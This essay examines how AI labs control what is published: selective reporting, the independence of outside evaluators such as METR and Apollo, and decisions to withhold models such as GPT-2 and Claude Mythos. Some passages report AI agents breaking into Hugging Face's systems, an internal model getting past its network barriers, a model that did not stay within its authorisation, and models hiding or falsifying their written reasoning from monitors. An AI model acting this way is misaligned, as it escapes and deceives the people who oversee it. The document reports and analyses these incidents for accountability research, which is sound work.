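Here a is the approval rate for favourable results and b is the rate for unfavourable ones. The true odds in the example are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Because a is three times b, the published odds are 4.5. A reader who knew a and b could calculate the true odds, but companies don't normally report how many papers they refuse.

Chance makes the problem worse. If many teams measure a writing tool that has no effect on how fast people work, each with a typical random error (a standard deviation) of 5 percentage points, about half will find a gain and half a loss. If the company publishes only the gains, the average published gain will be about 4 points (5 × √(2/π)). Readers will conclude that the tool works, even though every team reported its measurements honestly.

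Bak-Coleman and colleagues think something like this has happened with social media. Facebook employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. But the company acted during a 2020 surge in hate speech that later subsided on other platforms too, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or the first that seemed to work.

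The same team compared how strictly researchers tested findings that were good and bad for Facebook. Meta, its owner, had counted a benefit to well-being as real if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 10% of the time. In studies of the 2020 US election, Meta and its collaborators found that leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump. Chance alone would produce a result that strong 1.5% of the time, but the figure rose to 7.6% after they adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, and they called the result not significant. The adjustment is good practice, but even the adjusted figure is below the 10% threshold Meta had used for benefits.

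Some unfavourable results never reach a reviewer because nobody collects the data. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children who used its virtual reality headsets. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take such leaks as a sign that much more research is hidden. They may be right, but people leak what alarms them most, so leaks can't show how common it is to hide research. Medical researchers partly solve the problem by registering trials before they have results, so others can notice when a paper is missing, but AI labs have no general equivalent.

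### The dispute over evaluators' right to publish

Labs can bypass internal review by letting outsiders examine the evidence and write the report. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have editorial independence. A month later Reuters reported, in a story that The Indian Express carried, that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in some of its talks seemed to have changed.

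The companies feared that evaluators who worked in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed in one lab from working in another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the lab's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on the firms they work with. But in AI, a detail of how a lab trains its models may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that a model is dangerous.

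Anthropic replied that the account did not fairly describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally removed confidential information before publication and let evaluators disclose that it had made major redactions. Both replies confirm part of the account, since Anthropic said it approves some reports and OpenAI said it removes material from them.

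OpenAI had already used this power over a report on a serious incident. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

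OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. The two groups said they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that the published version had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

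That admission suggests that a lab can influence a report without a veto. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Nobody outside can compare the drafts to see how much the tone changed. The short time for the investigation also limited what the team could check itself. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent company is suing OpenAI.

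### Anthropic's three tiers

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish their conclusions about it. CNA describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

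| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides whether to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public | None |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | The evaluator, on similar terms to the second tier | METR |

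Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about as much access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* includes customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the areas these cover. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR can't force Anthropic to restore a passage, so objecting publicly works only if Anthropic cares about the criticism.

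An evaluator in the first tier is in a much weaker position. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it can't publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. That gives a new evaluator time to prove that it can keep secrets, but it also means that Anthropic will make this decision just after reading SecureBio's review.

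Within weeks, Anthropic made a large set of redactions to a METR report under a different agreement. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

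Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would also give other developers a roadmap for going faster. As with the GPT-4 report, readers can't tell which reason applies to a given omission. McCandlish also said the work was separate from the new scheme for embedded evaluators, so readers can't infer from these redactions how Anthropic will use its narrower powers under that scheme.

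METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers know what METR and Anthropic disagree about, but can't see most of the evidence that would help them decide who is right.

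In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had objected to relying on evaluators in this way. She thinks they are valuable, but that researchers haven't yet settled on methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An AI evaluator therefore has to use judgment, whereas a financial auditor can check accounts against accepted rules. Other researchers can't improve on the evaluator's judgment, or turn it into safety standards, without seeing the evidence behind it.

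### OpenAI's terms

In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI safety or the inner workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions. For six weeks, Transluce staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That second category could cover almost anything the team learns. Transluce can say publicly which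 requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This could be the most serious restriction, because labs often use their newest and most capable models internally before releasing them to the public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will read them.

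Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

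Critics thought the rules on conversations were especially restrictive. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who approaches them without OpenAI's pre-approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that evaluators also could not read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Someone who wants to report a problem is unlikely to use a process that alerts their employer.

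OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. It also says evaluators get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Attestation also has a legitimate use, because an employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour. Letting evaluators publish anonymous remarks marked as unconfirmed would address that risk and give OpenAI less control.

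### Questions to ask of an outside report

1. Who chose the evaluator, and could the lab reject members of its team? A check for conflicts of interest is reasonable, but the same power can keep out a known critic.

2. What does the evaluator receive from the lab? Anthropic's own test is that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR lives on donations and takes no fee, yet METR discloses that companies have given it access to their models and tokens, in effect free use of them. An organisation that studies unreleased models can't do its work if the labs shut it out.

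3. What did the evaluator ask to see, and what did the lab refuse? A report that lists only what the evaluator saw can make a narrow investigation look thorough.

4. Could employees speak to the evaluator in private, and could it publish what they told it?

5. Who controlled the wording? When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off the final version. That is more influence than a right to comment, though less than a right to approve.

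6. Did the lab remove anything that mattered to the conclusions? In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a short statement says that no important information is missing except where the text notes it. If a report has no such statement, readers can't tell whether the lab removed nothing or the evaluator had no right to mention it.

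7. Has the evaluator ever published a conclusion that this lab would have disliked? In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

8. If the evaluator's staff have not criticised the lab elsewhere, were they free to? The confidentiality policy published by METR (2026) tells employees not to comment on labs on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements about them outside official communications.

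## Deciding whether a result is too dangerous to publish

A lab may hesitate to publish a result because someone could use it to hurt people, or because it could speed up AI development in general and leave everyone less time to make powerful systems safe. The second harm could happen even if no reader had bad intentions. Whether a lab publishes a paper can depend on which harm it considers. A list of flaws in hospital software would help criminals without advancing AI. Every developer could build on a cheaper way to train language models, though it would be of little direct use to a criminal.

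### What attackers and defenders gain from a paper

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people trying to stop them.

Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they already know its contents or would soon work them out, and little if they can't understand it or lack the equipment and skills to use it. The people who gain most are good enough to apply a result but not good enough to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the lab releases. A new idea mostly helps expert teams, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who couldn't afford to train the model. A government that spreads disinformation may have researchers who don't need the paper, but many smaller groups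 have no such researchers.

Defenders gain from a paper only if they learn something new, a remedy exists, and they can get it to the people who need it. Papers about software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it online. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems. Some knowledge, such as the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, hardly helps defenders at all.

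Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often hard to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software patch can change that. A company could try to detect synthetic voices automatically, but it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Attackers can also learn to evade detectors. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, along with a detector for its output. When the team removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them.

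Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from this that publishing will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on argument and comparison and don't measure any harm. They also leave out the ordinary benefits of science, so a lab could agree that a paper will help criminals on balance and still have good reason to publish it.

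Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that someone else will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. If five labs find the same dangerous technique and each publishes because it expects the others to, their predictions come true only because they acted on them. But if only one lab follows this advice and the other four publish the next month, it may achieve very little.

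### An invented example of expected harm

Suppose a lab discovers that an AI model can get past the identity checks that banks use. H is the damage an attack would do if no bank had protected itself. Expected harm over the next year is:

expected harm = chance of attack × share undefended × H

The numbers in this example are invented. If the lab says nothing, the chance of an attack is 10%, and 80% of banks have no defence. Publishing raises the chance of an attack to 15%, but if the banks can respond, the undefended share drops to 30%.

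| | Chance of attack | Share undefended | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab says nothing | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08H |
| Lab publishes, banks can respond | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045H |
| Lab publishes, banks cannot respond | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12H |

Publishing makes an attack more likely whether or not the banks can respond, but it cuts the expected harm by almost half if they can and raises it by half if they can't. Publishing reduces expected harm only if it brings the undefended share below about 53% (0.08 ÷ 0.15).

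The banks also have to respond quickly. If they take four months, and an attack is equally likely at any time of year, the expected harm is 0.04H in those four months and 0.03H in the other eight. The total, 0.07H, is only slightly less than the expected harm from staying silent. If the banks take more than about five and a half months, silence would have been better for that year.

The lab can do better by warning the banks privately. If nobody leaks the result, the chance of attack stays at 10% while the undefended share falls to 30%, so expected harm is 0.03H. Security researchers follow the same reasoning when they tell a software company about a flaw before telling the public. But a private warning works only if the lab can identify the defenders and trust them to keep the result secret.

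### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI borrowed this practice from computer security in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fluent prose. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It published a paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, but withheld the training data, the training code and the three larger versions. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

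| Release date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, but didn't think people should rely on it alone. A detector that accurate can still flag more genuine articles than fakes. If 10,000 articles in a million were fake, and the detector were wrong about 5% of the time on both kinds, it would catch 9,500 fakes and also flag 49,500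 genuine articles.

When OpenAI released the largest version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or was unnecessary, because good fake reviews are hard to notice and few people had the largest version for most of the year.

Critics objected for different reasons. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first said that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later published one in full, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that researchers needed access to develop defences. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, thought the delay was futile. In August they published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of donated cloud computing. Gokaslan pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing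 software flaws often last only about a month. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that GPT-2 was too easy to copy but thought its staged release might set a useful precedent.

The students showed that two capable people with free computing could copy GPT-2, but not that a typical spammer could. By publishing their copy, they also made it unnecessary for spammers to make their own. Gokaslan's comparison with software shows a more serious weakness in OpenAI's plan. A software company can use a month's delay to write a patch, but no one could have taught the public to distrust fluent prose in the nine months that GPT-2 was delayed.

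### Microsoft's arrangement for approved researchers

In October 2025, Microsoft and its co-authors published a paper in *Science* about the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Anyone can read the paper, but it leaves out data and code that someone might misuse. IBBIS, an international biosecurity non-profit, manages access to that material case by case.

The material is divided into tiers by hazard. A researcher who wants some of it has to give their identity, employer and the purpose of the work. Biosecurity experts review the request, and an approved applicant signs an agreement on how to use the material. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the arrangement going, and the terms allow declassifying material that is no longer dangerous.

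GPT-2 would have been a poor fit for this scheme. A fairly small number of DNA suppliers and biosecurity researchers most need Microsoft's data, and IBBIS can check who they are, but nearly all readers needed protection from fake news in 2019. Even in biosecurity, a committee may turn away a good researcher who has no well-known employer, and it can't recall a file after an approved researcher leaks it.

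### Results that could speed up AI development

Checking who receives a paper doesn't help if a lab worries that the paper will speed up AI progress, because reputable AI researchers are the ones most able to build on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, adopted a stricter policy. In November 2018, its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

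Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number, so the user knows how large the rounding errors could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. If MIRI's work on safe AI turned out to be like that, he thought MIRI should share it as widely as possible. But the work might be more like probability theory, which can't sort cat pictures by itself but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares didn't think MIRI could tell in advance which its work would resemble, and he thought finding out might take years.

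His other reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider the risks of an idea before mentioning it. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted outsiders got much from them. In *On MIRI's new research directions*, an online discussion of the policy, one commenter thought the policy was sensible simply because it helped people focus. Someone could accept these reasons and still think MIRI had exaggerated the risk of publishing.

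Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's policy would at least show other researchers what happens when an organisation stops publishing, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018). In 2020 MIRI said the research had gone more slowly than it had hoped and that it was moving away from that work. Other researchers learned very little, because they never saw most of the work and can't tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure. By the time of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI had turned towards policy and outreach.

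In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI systems more capable, as distinct from research that makes them safer, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The company trained a first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers only after the gap with other companies' public systems had narrowed.

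Products can speed up a race even if the papers behind them stay secret. A product shows competitors what is possible, just as an announcement without a method does, and gives investors a reason to fund them. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought Claude had been ahead of every other public system when it came out, and feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were driving each other to go faster. The commenter had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay close enough to the front for its safety research to be relevant, but not to lead. That position was difficult to maintain, and a year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said that it beat its rivals on most common benchmarks.

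Secrecy can also slow down safety research. MIRI admitted that its policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems, and called this "a real cost and not worth dismissing". Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets outsiders see what labs are working on, which they need to know to hold labs accountable. MIRI answered that it could share particular findings with groups it trusted, and could publish its ideas once they were clear enough to be useful. This is reasonable for rough theoretical notes, but works less well for a finished safety test, which other labs could use immediately. A trusted group may also share MIRI's assumptions, which would make it less likely to spot mistakes in them.

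### Restricting or shelving whole models

In 2026 the leading labs began to hold back finished models because of what they could do. In April Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" in software and write the code to exploit them. Davies' *Why Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos Preview is too dangerous* (2026) says Anthropic thought cybercriminals and spies would abuse the model.

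Software flaws had been Shevlane and Dafoe's best example of knowledge that is safer in public. But they were thinking of people who find one flaw at a time. A model that finds thousands could leave programmers with more than they can fix, and an attacker with the model needs far less skill. Anthropic had a good reason to give defenders a head start, but it couldn't control how long that would last. Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which it planned to offer to a small set of companies.

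In August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" danger level in OpenAI's safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI soon planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

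The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, had a different problem. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorisation in internal tests. In November OpenAI said it had needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. A model like this could cause damage even when the user means well, so checking users isn't enough. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the fault lies in the technology itself, developers can delay publication until they have fixed it. That reasoning supports OpenAI's delay, provided OpenAI knows how to fix the fault.

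*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers struggled to control them in tests. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but the newest internal models sometimes leave that reasoning out or write a misleading version of it. Some staff wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

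The sources are anonymous, and Inc. Russia points out that outsiders can't judge the danger because the companies keep the details of these models secret. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, called such fears a distraction, though he also said the labs should shut down if their models prove unsafe. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI denied Mills's account in its reply. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and OpenAI's said new safety requirements could delay releases.

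Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An internal research model at OpenAI had already got past the barriers that separated it from outside networks, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October in response, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

Restricting a model to internal use doesn't slow down AI development either. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that staff use heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic said the model was one of many experimental versions it never meant to sell, so it was not withheld because of its dangers. But a lab that does withhold a dangerous model can use it in the same way, keeping it from criminals while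 using it to build a more capable one.

A lab can also publish what a withheld model produces. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that helped write it, but they have no similar way to check a lab's claim that the model is too dangerous to release. The lab might also have commercial reasons to withhold it.

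### Government review before publication

The labs made all these decisions themselves. In April 2026 the US federal government required no transparency from AI companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Some researchers would like the government to have a say before a lab publishes. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether American law would allow the government to classify dangerous AI research, as it does with research on nuclear weapons, or to require companies to get a licence before they release a model.

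Classifying research would be the harder policy to defend in court. American courts presume that a government order forbidding publication, known as a prior restraint, violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. To win such a case, the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

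In 1979, the government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. The judge already knew what nuclear weapons could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet caused any comparable destruction. Government lawyers could now cite the attack on Hugging Face, but it did far less damage than a nuclear bomb.

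Mark and Scher think licences for models would have a better chance in court. People write and discuss training algorithms, so courts would probably treat these as speech. Weights are machine instructions that nobody can read, so they are less likely to get the same protection. If this is right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing Claude Mythos Preview than from publishing a paper on how to train such a model. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. If licences do restrict speech, the government would have to set clear standards, decide promptly, justify each refusal and let companies appeal to a court. Setting clear standards may be hardest, since researchers haven't agreed on how to measure some of the most serious risks. Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate these obstacles.

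A law would also have to be enforced against researchers who don't want to obey it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists review before publication among 28 ways to enforce an international halt to the most advanced AI work. He ranks it eighth of the 12 measures for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, behind resident auditors and automated checks of their code. He cites an estimate that about half the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Inspectors have no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

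Scientists have sometimes kept dangerous results secret without a law requiring it. In 1940 physicists, led by Leo Szilard, began to withhold papers that might help Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The secrecy probably helped, but only because the Germans made a mistake. The physicists also had a common enemy, whereas AI labs compete with one another for customers and staff.

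A law requiring an official to review papers and releases would miss some of the dangers of 2026, even if every lab obeyed it. When OpenAI's research model got past its network barriers, OpenAI was still using the model internally, so the official would have had nothing to review.

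## Choosing how much to release and when

A lab that decides to publish a result can still withhold most of the details. It can announce only that it has solved a problem, or it can release everything outsiders would need to rebuild the system. Each additional thing it releases lets outsiders check more of the claim but also gives rivals more to copy.

### From a bare claim to the training data

| What the lab releases | What outsiders can check | What rivals can copy |
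|---|---|---|
| The claim | Almost nothing | The knowledge that someone has done it |
| Results | Whether the comparisons look fair, and any output that people can verify directly, such as a proof | A score to aim for |
| Method | Whether the explanation makes sense; a team with enough money can rebuild the system and compare | The idea, though not the engineering |
| Hosted access | How the model behaves on their own questions | The product's features, and answers they can use as training examples |
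| Code | The steps that the paper left out | Months of engineering |
| Weights | The same model as often as they like, including its inner workings | The finished model, without the cost of training it |
| Training data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions | The last ingredient for a model of their own |

With hosted access, people send questions to a model that runs on the lab's computers. A doctor can test a medical chatbot on her own cases this way, but the lab can change the model, so she may get different answers the next day. If the lab releases the weights, she can download a copy that stays the same.

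Labs often release these things out of order. OpenAI, for example, sells hosted access to models whose methods it keeps secret.

A lab can withdraw hosted access if something goes wrong, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, which is a reason to release less at first and more later. In an invented example, releasing a model's weights would bring $12 million in benefits over the next year, with a 10% chance that people would use them to do $200 million of damage. Releasing them today has an expected value of −$8 million (12 − 0.1 × 200). If the lab instead offers hosted access for six months and learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, it can release the weights only if they are safe. The weights would then bring $6 million in benefits over the rest of the year, so the expected value of waiting is $5.4 million (0.9 × 6), plus whatever the hosted access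 was worth.

The delay helps only if the lab learns something from it. If six months of hosted access would reveal the danger only half the time, the expected value falls to −$4.3 million (0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 200), and the lab would do better by never releasing the weights. OpenAI had this difficulty with GPT-2's staged release.

### A formal scheme with four levels

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure for research on whether AI systems are safe.

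| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the tests, overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason for the redactions |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders who agree to handle it responsibly |
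| L3, delayed release | The fact that the material exists and the reason for waiting; the material itself follows when the risk has fallen |

Navaie aims to separate the evidence for a claim from the capability behind it. He compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods private but publish trial plans and side effects. An AI lab could likewise publish every result of a safety test, including the failures, and share the prompts that made the model misbehave only with vetted researchers.

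He also proposes that a committee make the decision. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. The committee would record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a partial release would be enough, which level applies, and when to reconsider. A short public log entry would list the level, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering and the committee members' names. Anyone could challenge the decision, and at least half the members of the committee hearing the challenge would have to be new.

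Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to tell readers of the GPT-4 report which omissions protected the public. But the scheme doesn't properly handle legitimate trade secrets, which AI companies are likely to want to protect. Navaie says the four levels cover them too, yet the committee's form only has questions about misuse. A company that wants to keep a harmless but valuable training method secret would have to withhold it without approval or invent a danger to put on the form.

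The scheme is one researcher's proposal, and the evidence that the field needs it is still limited. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment. Only one met his standard for transparency, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. He judged all the papers himself, and the sample is so small that the true share of transparent papers could be from about 2% to 40%.

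### The AlphaFold releases

Since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, have released less of each new system.

| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | Isomorphic's drug design engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2020 | May 2024 | February 2026 |
| Method | July 2021 | May 2024 | Withheld |
| Code to run the model | July 2021 | November 2024 | Withheld |
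| Weights | July 2021, at first for non-commercial use | November 2024, on request, for non-commercial use | Withheld |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 after it won the CASP contest but didn't publish the full method for more than seven months, saying in the meantime that it was preparing a detailed paper and open-source code. In that time, DeepMind's claim, scores and outline of the method were enough for a strong academic team to get close. Working partly from what DeepMind had said at the CASP conference, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, which was somewhat less accurate. The group posted a paper on it in June 2021, a month before DeepMind's paper came out in *Nature*.

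DeepMind still left out the training code and a large set of sequence alignments, both of which other researchers needed to train the model themselves. The alignments line up related proteins so that the model can compare them. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, DeepMind had worked only from public data, but producing the alignments takes so much computing power that many groups adapted the finished AlphaFold 2 instead of retraining it.

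Mohammed AlQuraishi, now a professor at Columbia University, co-founded OpenFold in 2021 to fill these gaps. The project used four million hours of donated computing to produce a set of alignments, which it released publicly with training code. By June 2022, eleven months after DeepMind's paper, OpenFold had trained its own version of the model. The team found that the model reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training time. Nobody could have learned this from DeepMind's weights, because they come from the end of training.

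Drug companies pay for much of OpenFold's work, although they aren't known for open science. Understanding AI reports that they did not want to depend on Google. They also get a say in the project's priorities and can use its models before the public can. Sharing a model costs each company less than building one alone, and because these companies earn their money from drugs, they don't lose a product when OpenFold gives the model away.

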